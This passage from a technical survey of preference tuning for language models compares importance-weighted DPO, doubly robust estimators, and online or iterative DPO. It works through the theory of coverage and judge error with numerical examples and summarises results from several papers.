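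They tried several caps, and $\log\epsilon = 1$ ($\epsilon \approx 2.7$) worked best, with a win rate of about 92% and the largest KL divergence. A low cap restricts how far the policy can move. They argue that with a very high cap, a few pairs with large weights could outweigh the rest.

The levelling off resembles early stopping. During training, the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the stored responses fell, so fewer and fewer pairs contributed to the updates. Nguyen and colleagues explain this in terms of positivity. Importance sampling can't represent responses outside the support of the reference policy, and they consider the resulting bias helpful because the method stops updating the policy where it has no data.

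The falling average also shows that the method no longer estimates what it was meant to. If the reference policy generated the data, the uncapped ratio should average 1 throughout training, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. An average well below 1 is the warning sign from the earlier check on weights that the policy has moved its probability to responses missing from the dataset. A square-root KL of 5.5 means a KL divergence of about 30. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, representing such a policy with the reference's responses would take on the order of $e^{30}$ of them, or ten trillion. So the weights reduce the influence of pairs that the policy has become less likely to generate, but they don't make the old pairs representative of the new policy.

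That may still be useful, since ordinary early stopping requires someone to evaluate checkpoints and pick the best. But falling weights alone might not stop training. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which partly cancels any slow, uniform shrinkage in the gradients. The learning rate also declined on a schedule, though this was true for the competing methods too.

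On other data the gains were smaller. For the Anthropic-HH conversations, the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen one 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. (The results table names the judge as GPT-4, but the appendix names it as GPT-4o mini.) The standard deviations over three runs were below 1 point, but the win rates were measured on 256 prompts, which gives each a standard error of nearly 3 points. On AlpacaEval 2 the method scored 6.33%, between DPO's 5.81% and $\chi$-PO's 6.85%.

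### The gradient term that goes missing

WPO holds its weight fixed during differentiation, although the weight depends on the policy. The machine-learning researcher Cho, in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, a blog post without experiments, works out what the gradient would otherwise contain. Cho argues that DPO should minimize its loss $\ell$ on pairs from the current policy, because those are the responses people will actually see. The average to minimize is then

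$$J = \sum_{y_w,\,y_l} \pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)$$

where the label is left implicit. The policy now appears in three places, and the product rule gives (with two signs in the original corrected)

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from }\pi}\Big[\nabla\ell \;+\; \ell\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w) + \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO gradient, which changes how the policy ranks the responses in a pair. The second term changes how often the policy generates those responses, and it disappears when the weight is a constant. Cho considers the second term extremely important because it makes the policy likely to generate the responses that DPO has trained it to rank.

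Restoring this term would be dangerous on stored data, though. At the first step with $\beta = 0.1$, every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and a DPO coefficient of 0.05. Training moves against the gradient, so the coefficient would be $-0.69 + 0.05 = -0.64$ on the chosen response's log-probability and $-0.69 - 0.05 = -0.74$ on the rejected response's, making both responses less likely. With unlimited fresh samples, the equal downward pushes would cancel because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages zero over the policy's own output. A fixed dataset doesn't guarantee this cancellation, and a large enough model could bring the weighted loss close to zero by making every stored response improbable.

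Even with fresh samples, the term may push the policy toward worse responses. If two responses are equally good, no policy can predict the label, and the best possible loss is 0.69. If one is excellent and the other terrible, the loss can be close to zero. A policy could therefore lower its average loss by sometimes writing terrible responses, since comparisons with them are easy to predict. Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, normally leaves the term out as well.

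Holding the weight constant also has a benefit that Nguyen and colleagues prove. Near $\Delta = 0$, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\ln 2 - \tfrac12\beta\Delta + \tfrac18\beta^2\Delta^2$$

The squared part, $\Delta^2$, keeps the policy near the reference. Its gradient, averaged over pairs sampled from the policy, is proportional to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the penalty in the RLHF objective. This generally doesn't hold for an unweighted average over stored pairs, which may be why DPO restrains the policy so little once it has drifted. The proof does not differentiate the weight, and Cho's extra term would break this proportionality.

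Cho advises drawing new pairs from the current model as often as is practical and using importance sampling in between. Cho expects the variance of the weighted gradient to grow rapidly as the policy changes.

### Adding a preference model

Doubly robust estimation can shrink the term that extreme weights multiply. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use it for preference tuning in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They replace the DPO loss with the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one from the model that generated the data. This objective makes sense even if no set of rewards explains the judge's choices.

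The method needs two estimates. One is a preference model $\hat g(y, y')$, which predicts how often the judge would prefer $y$ to $y'$. The other is $\hat\mu$, an estimate of the behaviour policy, which they call the reference policy. For a stored pair with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $z$ be 1 if the judge preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\mu(y_1)}-\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\mu(y_2)}\right)\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

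and the estimate is the average over all stored pairs. The first part compares fresh samples from the policy with the stored responses, using predicted preferences and no new labels. The second corrects the predictions with the real labels. Suppose the ratios are 3 and 0.5, the model predicts that $y_1$ wins 60% of the time, and $y_1$ does win. The correction is $\tfrac12\times2.5\times0.4 = 0.5$. When $y_1$ loses, it is $-0.75$. If the prediction of 60% is right, these average out to zero, so wrong ratios do no harm.

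Each ratio here covers a single response, because the other response in the comparison still comes from the behaviour policy. This avoids the product of two ratios that makes pair weights unstable.

The estimate is consistent (it approaches the true value as the data grows) if either $\hat\mu$ or $\hat g$ is correct. When $\hat g$ is wrong, its predictions for the two orders of a pair must still add up to 1, or a bias remains even with a perfect $\hat\mu$. The theory also assumes that the ratios have an upper limit. When both estimates are wrong, the relative error in $\hat\mu$ matters, and it can be large for long responses. If $\hat\mu$ is 1% too high on every token, it is more than seven times too high on a 200-token response.

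Xu and colleagues checked the consistency result with a small model that writes film reviews, for which they could compute the true preference probability, 0.681. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and $\hat\mu$ by using a model without the relevant fine-tuning. The error became small as the data grew if either one was intact, but when both were spoiled it was much larger and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs.

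Xu and colleagues train the policy to maximize this estimate minus a KL penalty, and they cap the ratios. GPT-4o mini judged the results. On summaries, the method clearly beat both DPO and PPO, even though its estimate of the behaviour policy came from different data and was probably wrong. On the Anthropic-HH conversations, a version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and was about level with DPO, while a version with a more general preference model did best. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights, since the method also trains on fresh responses scored by a preference model, which DPO doesn't do. Xu and colleagues warn that the variance may remain a problem when the policy is far from the data.

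*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that reduces variance without a correcting weight. The method starts with the ordinary loss on the stored pairs, subtracts the expected loss on those pairs under an auxiliary preference model, and adds the expected loss under the same model on many fresh pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote the data, these two terms cancel on average, even if the auxiliary model is inaccurate. If the model is also accurate, they remove much of the noise from which pairs happened to enter the dataset.

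According to the abstract, judges preferred 77–81% of the method's responses to the baselines' on Anthropic-HH. But the training target is still the average over the reference policy's pairs. In the earlier example of a one-parameter policy with two conflicting comparisons, the method would estimate the same compromise more precisely, without moving it toward the responses the policy now writes. Ye and colleagues also show that the variance reduction disappears when the main model can fit the preferences exactly.

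### Can the model still learn something new?

The exact correcting weight can defeat the purpose of training on a stronger model's answers, which is to teach the model to do what it doesn't already do. Those answers are unlikely by definition, so they get little weight. In the three-response example, C has the highest reward, but the correction reduces its share of the data from half to one in 10,000. Sampling from the policy would produce C just as rarely, so the problem is the on-policy target.

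WPO's weights are much less extreme than that. If every token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.8, and one is replaced with a fact that the model gives a probability of 0.01, the geometric mean falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each token separately, makes the gradient on that token a hundred times smaller. WPO reduces the weight more when a whole answer is in an unfamiliar style. If the geometric mean is 0.3 for that answer and 0.7 for the rejected response, the pair has a weight of 0.21, about a third of the weight it would have if both were 0.8.

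Zhou and colleagues also tested the two factors separately. Using only the rejected response's factor worked about as well as full WPO. Using only the chosen response's factor always did worse than WPO and, in most settings, worse than DPO. This suggests that the benefit comes from giving less weight to pairs with unlikely rejected responses, and that favouring likely chosen responses can hurt. Gate-DPO similarly weakens the push on unlikely rejected responses. Neglecting unlikely chosen responses probably doesn't do serious damage in full WPO, though, because removing the chosen response's factor generally didn't improve results.

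WPO got its best results on both models with hybrid data, ahead of training only on the model's own responses, so the GPT-4-turbo answers seem to have remained useful despite their lower weights. The objection applies less to importance-sampled DPO early in training, when every pair has the same weight. The risk comes later, because a pair's weight drops whenever the rejected response's likelihood falls further than the chosen one's rises, even if the chosen response is still very unlikely.

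All of this evidence comes from summaries and general conversation, where the starting models were already fairly competent. The letter puzzles, on which Dynamic Fine-Tuning's objective scored zero, would be a harder test. If both responses in a puzzle pair had an average per-token probability of 0.01, WPO's unadjusted weight would be 0.0001. Such a small weight might matter little if the dataset contained only such pairs, since AdamW largely ignores the overall scale of the gradient. But if the dataset also contained everyday pairs with a weight of 0.64, each puzzle pair would count for about one 6,400th as much as an everyday pair, and the model would probably learn nothing from it.

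## Does sampling from the current model solve the problem?

Reweighting changes how much each stored pair counts, but it can't supply responses that the dataset lacks. Sampling from the current model can. *Online DPO* repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A judge, usually a reward model or another language model, picks a chosen and a rejected response.
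3. The trainer takes one gradient step on the DPO loss for these pairs.
4. The trainer discards the pairs and starts again with the updated model.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that human labels at every step would be prohibitively expensive.

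*Iterative DPO* refreshes the data less often. It trains on a whole dataset, generates new responses with the resulting model, and repeats. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places these methods on one scale, the number of updates $s$ between refreshes. Online DPO has $s=1$, and ordinary offline DPO never refreshes the data.

At the moment of sampling, the behaviour policy is the current policy ($\mu=\pi$), so the implicit weight is 1 for every response, however unlikely, and for every pair. The correcting weight is also 1 and needs no cap. Both weights start to move away from 1 with the first update. At $s=100$, the last update before a refresh uses responses from a model that is 99 updates old.

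The weight is exactly 1 only if the sampler draws from the policy's own distribution, which common sampling settings alter. In the earlier example, a model continues "The film was" with "good" 70% of the time, "great" 20% and three other words 10%. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power $1/0.7$ and rescales, which favours likely words. A top-p cutoff of 0.9 then keeps the fewest top words needed to reach 90%. Only "good" (86%) and "great" (14%) remain. Their implicit weights are 1.22 and 0.72, and the other three words never appear in the data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, used these settings for the data they call on-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without a cutoff.

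### How each round can improve the next

A weight of 1 doesn't by itself explain why fresh samples should help. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer an explanation based on coverage. They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the response, and $\theta$ is what training adjusts. The target $\pi^*$ is DPO's exact solution, and its parameters $\theta^*$ lie within a distance $R$ of the start.

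Coverage compares how much the features vary under the target and under the sampler:

$$C(\pi\to\pi^*) = \max_v\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(v\cdot\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(v\cdot\phi)}$$

The variances are computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts, and the maximum is over all combinations $v$ of the features. A smaller $C$ means better coverage. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer includes a worked example, which the target does half of the time and the sampler 1% of the time. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so $C$ is about 25. Two responses from the target differ in this feature 50% of the time, compared with about 2% for two responses from the sampler. The model therefore needs about 25 times as many pairs from the sampler as from the target to learn the same amount about worked examples.

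$C$ is never larger than the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi$. It can be much smaller because many responses share a feature. A sampler may have almost no chance of generating a particular 200-token response and still cover its features well.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among all policies within distance $r$ of the target. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a learner with $n$ labelled pairs from the starting model, the worst-case error in $\theta$ is at least of order $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. This lower bound applies to any method that uses only these pairs, so reweighting them cannot avoid it. If another model generated the pairs, that model's coverage replaces $C(R)$.

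On-policy DPO can do better because its sampler changes. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round draws $n$ new pairs from the latest policy and minimizes the DPO loss on those pairs alone, always with $\pi_0$ as the reference. If the policy is within a distance $r_k$ of the target before a round, then afterwards, with high probability, it is within a distance $r_{k+1}$ given by

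$$r_{k+1}^2 = \text{constant}\times\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A policy closer to the target has better coverage (a lower $C$), so its pairs are more informative and the next error is smaller. For example, if the constant is 1, the starting distance is 3, and $C(r)=e^{2r}$, the crude upper limit that always holds, then $C$ starts at 403. With 800 pairs per round, the distance falls to 0.71, then 0.072, then 0.038, while $C$ falls to 4.1, 1.15 and 1.08. If all 2,400 pairs came from the starting model instead, the same formula would give a distance of 0.41, and reaching 0.038 would take about 280,000 pairs.

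But the batches must be large enough. With 40 pairs per round, the formula gives 3.2 after the first round, which is no improvement on 3, so it doesn't guarantee improvement in later rounds either. The theorem requires batches of at least order $C(R)$. With batches that large, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the number of rounds needed grows only like $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ and the total number of pairs like $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$.

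This total leaves out the pairs needed to reach high precision with noisy labels. In the example, further rounds of 800 pairs would stall at a distance of about 0.037, because each round uses only its own noisy labels. The full total is the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. At high precision, the number of pairs still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but coverage no longer multiplies that term. Kim and colleagues infer that training may need the most pairs early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

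The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The features must stay fixed, whereas a neural network's features change as it learns. Some setting of $\theta$ must match the target exactly, and each round must find the exact minimum of its loss. The judge must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. The constants are also very large. For 4,096 features, the width of Llama-3-8B's final layer, the theorem guarantees improvement only with at least 40 billion pairs per round. It describes a plausible mechanism, but we can't use it to predict how much fresh sampling will help a real model.

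### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction by training Pythia-1.4B to summarize Reddit posts. On-policy DPO generated and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Over five runs, the on-policy version improved quickly and kept improving, while the offline version levelled off early and even got worse after its first pass. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. This rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, and to 41.3% after three offline passes. Offline training was slightly ahead on ARC and TruthfulQA, two question-answering benchmarks.

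Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the responses of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the chat responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two judges:

| Responses refreshed | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge |
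|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

The starting model wrote the offline responses, so every version began with on-policy data and the gap arose later in training. Refreshing the responses every 10 updates worked about as well as refreshing them at every update, and in mathematics even waiting 100 updates made no clear difference. The implicit weights apparently don't have to stay at exactly 1. On chat, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found that waiting 100 updates ($s=100$) was too unstable with their settings.

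Neither experiment separates the effect of fresh responses from the effect of more responses. The chat runs lasted 1,500 updates, and 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts. Offline training could pass over the same responses about 47 times, while online training used new ones on every pass. In the summarization test, the on-policy version had five times as many distinct pairs. A fairer control would generate the same number of pairs from the starting model in advance. The theory predicts that on-policy training would still do better, but these experiments don't test that.

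In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported that human raters preferred models trained with online AI feedback to models trained offline or with RLHF. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) also favoured on-policy sampling. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, using the same loss for both. The online judge was trained on the same preference pairs as the offline method, so the online method had no additional human labels. It still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. Offline training improved when its responses came from something close to the starting policy, but neither the variety nor the quality of the responses explained the gap by itself.

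Repeated rounds also require a choice of reference policy. If the reference stays fixed, the target is $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled, after any number of rounds. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, $K$ exact rounds give $\pi_0\exp(Kr/\beta)$, again rescaled. In the earlier example where responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, C has a probability of 0.06% at the fixed target but 96% after ten rounds with a moving reference. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed reference. But when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in mathematics training, the model's responses sometimes became extremely short and its accuracy fell. The better choice may depend on how close each round gets to its target.

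### When the model's own responses are worse training data

Sun and colleagues gave three models two rounds of DPO in every order of off-policy and on-policy data. The off-policy pairs were the UltraFeedback responses by other models. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference tuning, whereas Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

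| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 did best with on-policy data in both rounds. Zephyr did worst with that order, and scored 14 points higher when it started with off-policy data. Phi-2 did slightly better with off-policy data in both rounds, but a win rate near 5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of almost 1 point, so its results barely distinguish the four orders. Off-policy data also worked better for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which had low scores too.

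To explain this, Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and benefits from diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits from high-quality pairs. To identify the stage, they have the judge compare the model's own responses with those in the dataset, and they recommend on-policy data if the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons. Llama-3's responses won at least 62% and Phi-2's at most 25%. Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after an off-policy round. The test failed once, when Zephyr's responses won 58% after an on-policy round but off-policy data then raised its score by 8.5 points and on-policy data by only 5.5.

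Another of their experiments counts against the simpler explanation this test suggests, that better responses make better training data whoever wrote them. They trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, whose responses beat the dataset's chosen ones 59% of the time. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses (5.6) and far less than the UltraFeedback pairs (12.7). After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5, and more UltraFeedback pairs added 3.0.

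Sun and colleagues attribute the first-round result to diversity, which they measure as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair. This gap is closer to a measure of contrast within a pair than of variety across the dataset. Two responses from the same model tend to be similar, and a model that fits the judge's preferences poorly may learn more from pairs that differ clearly.

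Pan and colleagues put more emphasis on the chosen response. They trained a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from other models sorted into five levels of quality. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best response and varied the quality of the rejected one. The model scored 12.7% before preference training, so off-policy data can bring large gains when its chosen responses are good.

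Pan and colleagues improved results further by replacing part of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself. With good chosen responses, a 10% share of these pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. With poor chosen responses, the same shares raised it from 25.8% to only 27.7% and 27.4%. This fits the WPO finding that most of the benefit came from giving less weight to unlikely rejected responses, since a model's own responses are seldom unlikely under that model.

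Sampling only the rejected responses from the current model, however, makes their ratio $\mu/\pi$ equal to 1 but leaves the chosen responses' ratio uncorrected. Pan and colleagues show that if every rejected response is sampled this way and $\beta$ is small, training is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A small $\beta$ keeps the DPO coefficient nearly constant, so the rejected term in the gradient averages to nearly zero over the policy's own samples, apart from a weak KL penalty. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses scored 35.8%.

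*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, concludes instead that the origin of the data matters, not its quality. Training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from the smaller model aya-3B, rather than on its own, improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. But the smaller model may also have written worse responses, so this comparison can't separate the effect of origin from that of quality.

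### Good responses that never come up

An implicit weight of 1 doesn't help with a response that the sampler never produces. If a response has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$ and $n=64$, this is

$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 0.062$$

or about 6%. An even chance would take 693 samples, and online DPO with two samples per prompt has a 0.2% chance.

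Sampling from the current model is more likely to find a rare behavior that can appear on any prompt than a rare answer to a single prompt. Suppose the model adds a useful warning to one response in 1,000, whatever the prompt. With two samples for each of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, roughly 120 pairs would contain such a warning, and the model could learn from them to give warnings elsewhere. But if the rare response is the correct solution to one particular problem, samples from other prompts may not help. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped every mathematics problem for which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so a problem the model almost never solved usually contributed nothing. Skipping these problems removed roughly half of each batch.

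Theoretical results show the same limit. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work proving that when the starting model almost never gives the best response, any learner that begins by sampling from that model needs a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage $C$ just to find it. Their hybrid sampler avoids this limit by adding responses from a fixed, specially designed distribution. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference optimization as mostly reshaping what the model already does.

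When DPO's data can't contain a response, no label favours that response directly, so any increase in its probability is a side effect of training on other responses. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO never changes the probability of such a response, but this is too strong for a softmax model. There, the probability changes when the logits of other responses change, and shared parameters can change it further.

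On-policy training can also make rare responses rarer. In the mathematics runs, the average *entropy* of the next token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell sharply in every version except the offline one. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the responses used for training, so a fall in the offline model would not have shown up. As the distribution narrows, each round samples fewer alternatives. This improves coverage if the policy is narrowing toward the target, but a policy that settles on a mediocre answer too early will stop generating better ones.

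### Errors of the judge and the cost of generation

A fixed dataset can have human labels, but responses sampled during training need a judge that can label them quickly enough, and the model then learns the judge's preferences, including its mistakes. If a judge overrates long answers by 0.5 units of reward, DPO's exact solution with $\beta=0.1$ inflates their probability relative to short ones by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$. Offline training with the same labels has the same target, but on-policy training reaches it faster and continually uses the judge to score responses unlike those it learned from.

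In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length, so they chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score. Online training on chat alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate roughly doubled or tripled, depending on the judge. Mixing in mathematics problems with checkable answers raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3% without hurting the chat results. Tang and colleagues found that, in both online and offline training, performance under a separate, more trusted judge first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

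Choosing a better judge isn't straightforward either. *AIR* (2025) compared two judges on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better of two responses. The DPO model trained using the judge that scored 84.0 averaged 1.4 points higher across benchmarks than the model trained using the judge that scored 94.3.

Generating responses requires additional computation. A model can process every token of a stored response at once during training, but it has to write a new response one token at a time. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation, or 16 when they combined mathematics and chat. Less frequent refreshing reduces waiting, because the model can write all the responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the number of responses. Sun and colleagues use only 2,000 prompts to compare the model's responses with those in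 the dataset. They estimate that this takes about 3% of the computation of one pass of DPO training, so developers can run the comparison before deciding whether to do a full round of sampling.

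## Are fresh samples or truncated weights the better choice?

Fresh samples need a judge to score them, while reweighting can reuse labels that already exist. A small example shows how much error each choice leaves. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Quality | Data $\mu$ | Policy $\pi$ | Correcting weight $\pi/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
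| Fair | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 60 |

We want to estimate the average quality of the policy's responses, which is $0.1\times0.2 + 0.3\times0.5 + 0.6\times0.9 = 0.71$. We have 100 stored responses with accurate scores. The root-mean-square error of an estimate is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and its variance.

The plain average of the stored scores has an expected value of $0.70\times0.2 + 0.29\times0.5 + 0.01\times0.9 = 0.294$, so its bias is −0.416. Its standard error is only 0.015, and its total error is 0.42.

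Full correcting weights remove the bias. But each good response in the dataset now adds $60\times0.9/100 = 0.54$ to the estimate, which is about 0.17 with no good response, 0.71 with one and 1.25 with two. The chance of having none is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{100}\Big(0.70\times0.029^2 + 0.29\times0.517^2 + 0.01\times54^2 - 0.71^2\Big) = 0.287$$

which gives an error of 0.54, worse than using no weights at all.

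A cap of 30 halves the good response's weight. The truncation bias formula gives a bias of $0.01\times(60-30)\times0.9 = 0.27$. The standard error is also about 0.27, so the total error is 0.38. With 100 responses, no other cap gives a noticeably lower error, but finding this cap requires already knowing the answer. Ionides's square-root rule would set the cap at 10 and give an error of 0.46.

| Method | Error with 100 responses | Error with 1,000 responses |
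|---|---|---|
| Stored, unweighted | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Stored, full weights | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Stored, weights capped at 30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Stored, full weights divided by their sum | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Fresh, accurate judge | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Fresh, judge 0.05 too high or too low | 0.056 | 0.051 |

Full weights become more accurate than capped weights at about 300 responses, because more data reduces the variance but leaves the cap's bias at 0.27. Dividing the weights by their sum is more accurate than either. With 100 responses, about 94% of the squared error of this third method comes from datasets that contain no good response, which no weighting can fix.

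With 100 responses, fresh samples work much better than weighted stored ones, even when the inaccurate judge scores them. But collecting more samples doesn't reduce that judge's error. With about 700 or more accurately labelled stored responses, normalized weights do at least as well as any number of fresh responses scored by that judge.

### From an average to a gradient

Training uses a gradient, and errors of the same size in an average can have very different effects on it. Suppose each of the three responses has its own logit and training raises each response's log-probability in proportion to its quality. The average push on each logit is then:

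| Method | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples, or full weights | −0.051 | −0.063 | +0.114 |
| No weights | +0.111 | +0.057 | −0.167 |
| Weights capped at 30 | −0.024 | +0.018 | +0.006 |
| Capped at 30, after subtracting 0.71 from each quality | −0.045 | −0.046 | +0.091 |

Without weights, training would favour the poor response because it makes up most of the dataset and has a positive score. With the cap alone, the fair response gains most. First subtracting the average quality, called a *baseline* in reinforcement learning, gives an update in almost exactly the right direction and about 80% of the right size. On fresh data, a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so a judge that overrates every response by 0.05 does no harm on average, but one that favours long responses over short ones does.

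Kim and Barke split the squared error of a gradient into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat u - g\|^2 = (\alpha-1)^2\|g\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat u - u\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the intended gradient, $\hat u$ is the estimate, and $u$ is its average. The factor $\alpha$ measures how much too long or too short $u$ is, and $r$ is the component of $u$ perpendicular to $g$. The last term is the variance. In the table, the cap alone turns the gradient by about 80 degrees, while the cap with a baseline mostly shortens it. Changing the learning rate can often correct a wrong length, unless the objective also has a KL penalty. In that case, multiplying the reward part by $\alpha$ divides the penalty's relative weight by $\alpha$.

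The noise from full weights does not always average out over many steps. Each noisy step changes the policy from which the next step starts, so a run that has reinforced the wrong response may not recover. In a simulation, Kim and Barke started with a policy that gave responses worth 1 about 60% of the time, but drew the training data from a sampler that gave them only 3 times in 100,000 and favored responses worth 0.5. With full weights, over 80% of runs with batches of 16 ended with an average reward below 0.9, as did 5.5% of runs with batches of 256. No run that sampled from the policy itself ended below 0.9, although the average update was the same as with full weights.

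DPO is less exposed to the bias, since with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, the policy it learns doesn't depend on how often each pair appears. It still needs pairs that contain the good response. Of 100 pairs drawn from this dataset, about two would include a good response, and 13% of samples of that size would include none.

### Letting a stronger model begin the response

The two remedies can be combined with other sources of data. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to balance the quality of responses against their consistency with the policy. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the first few tokens of each response, and the model being trained writes the rest. A reward model scores five such responses per prompt, and the best and worst form a preference pair.

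The implicit weight stays manageable when the stronger model writes only the first few tokens and the policy writes the rest. If the stronger model gives each of four opening tokens a probability of 0.8 and the policy gives each 0.2, the weight is $4^4 = 256$, however long the response is. If the stronger model wrote 200 tokens, a ratio of only 1.1 per token would give a weight of about 190 million.

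To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues used WPO's adjusted geometric mean of the token probabilities. For Gemma-2-9B the results on UltraFeedback prompts were:

| Responses written by | Reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger model | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| The policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| The stronger model, then the policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

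The order was the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 46.9, 48.1 and 50.6. Openings of 2 to 10 tokens worked best. Longer openings, up to about 50 tokens, raised the reward further but made the responses less consistent with the policy. Two responses per prompt worked as well as five from ordinary sampling.

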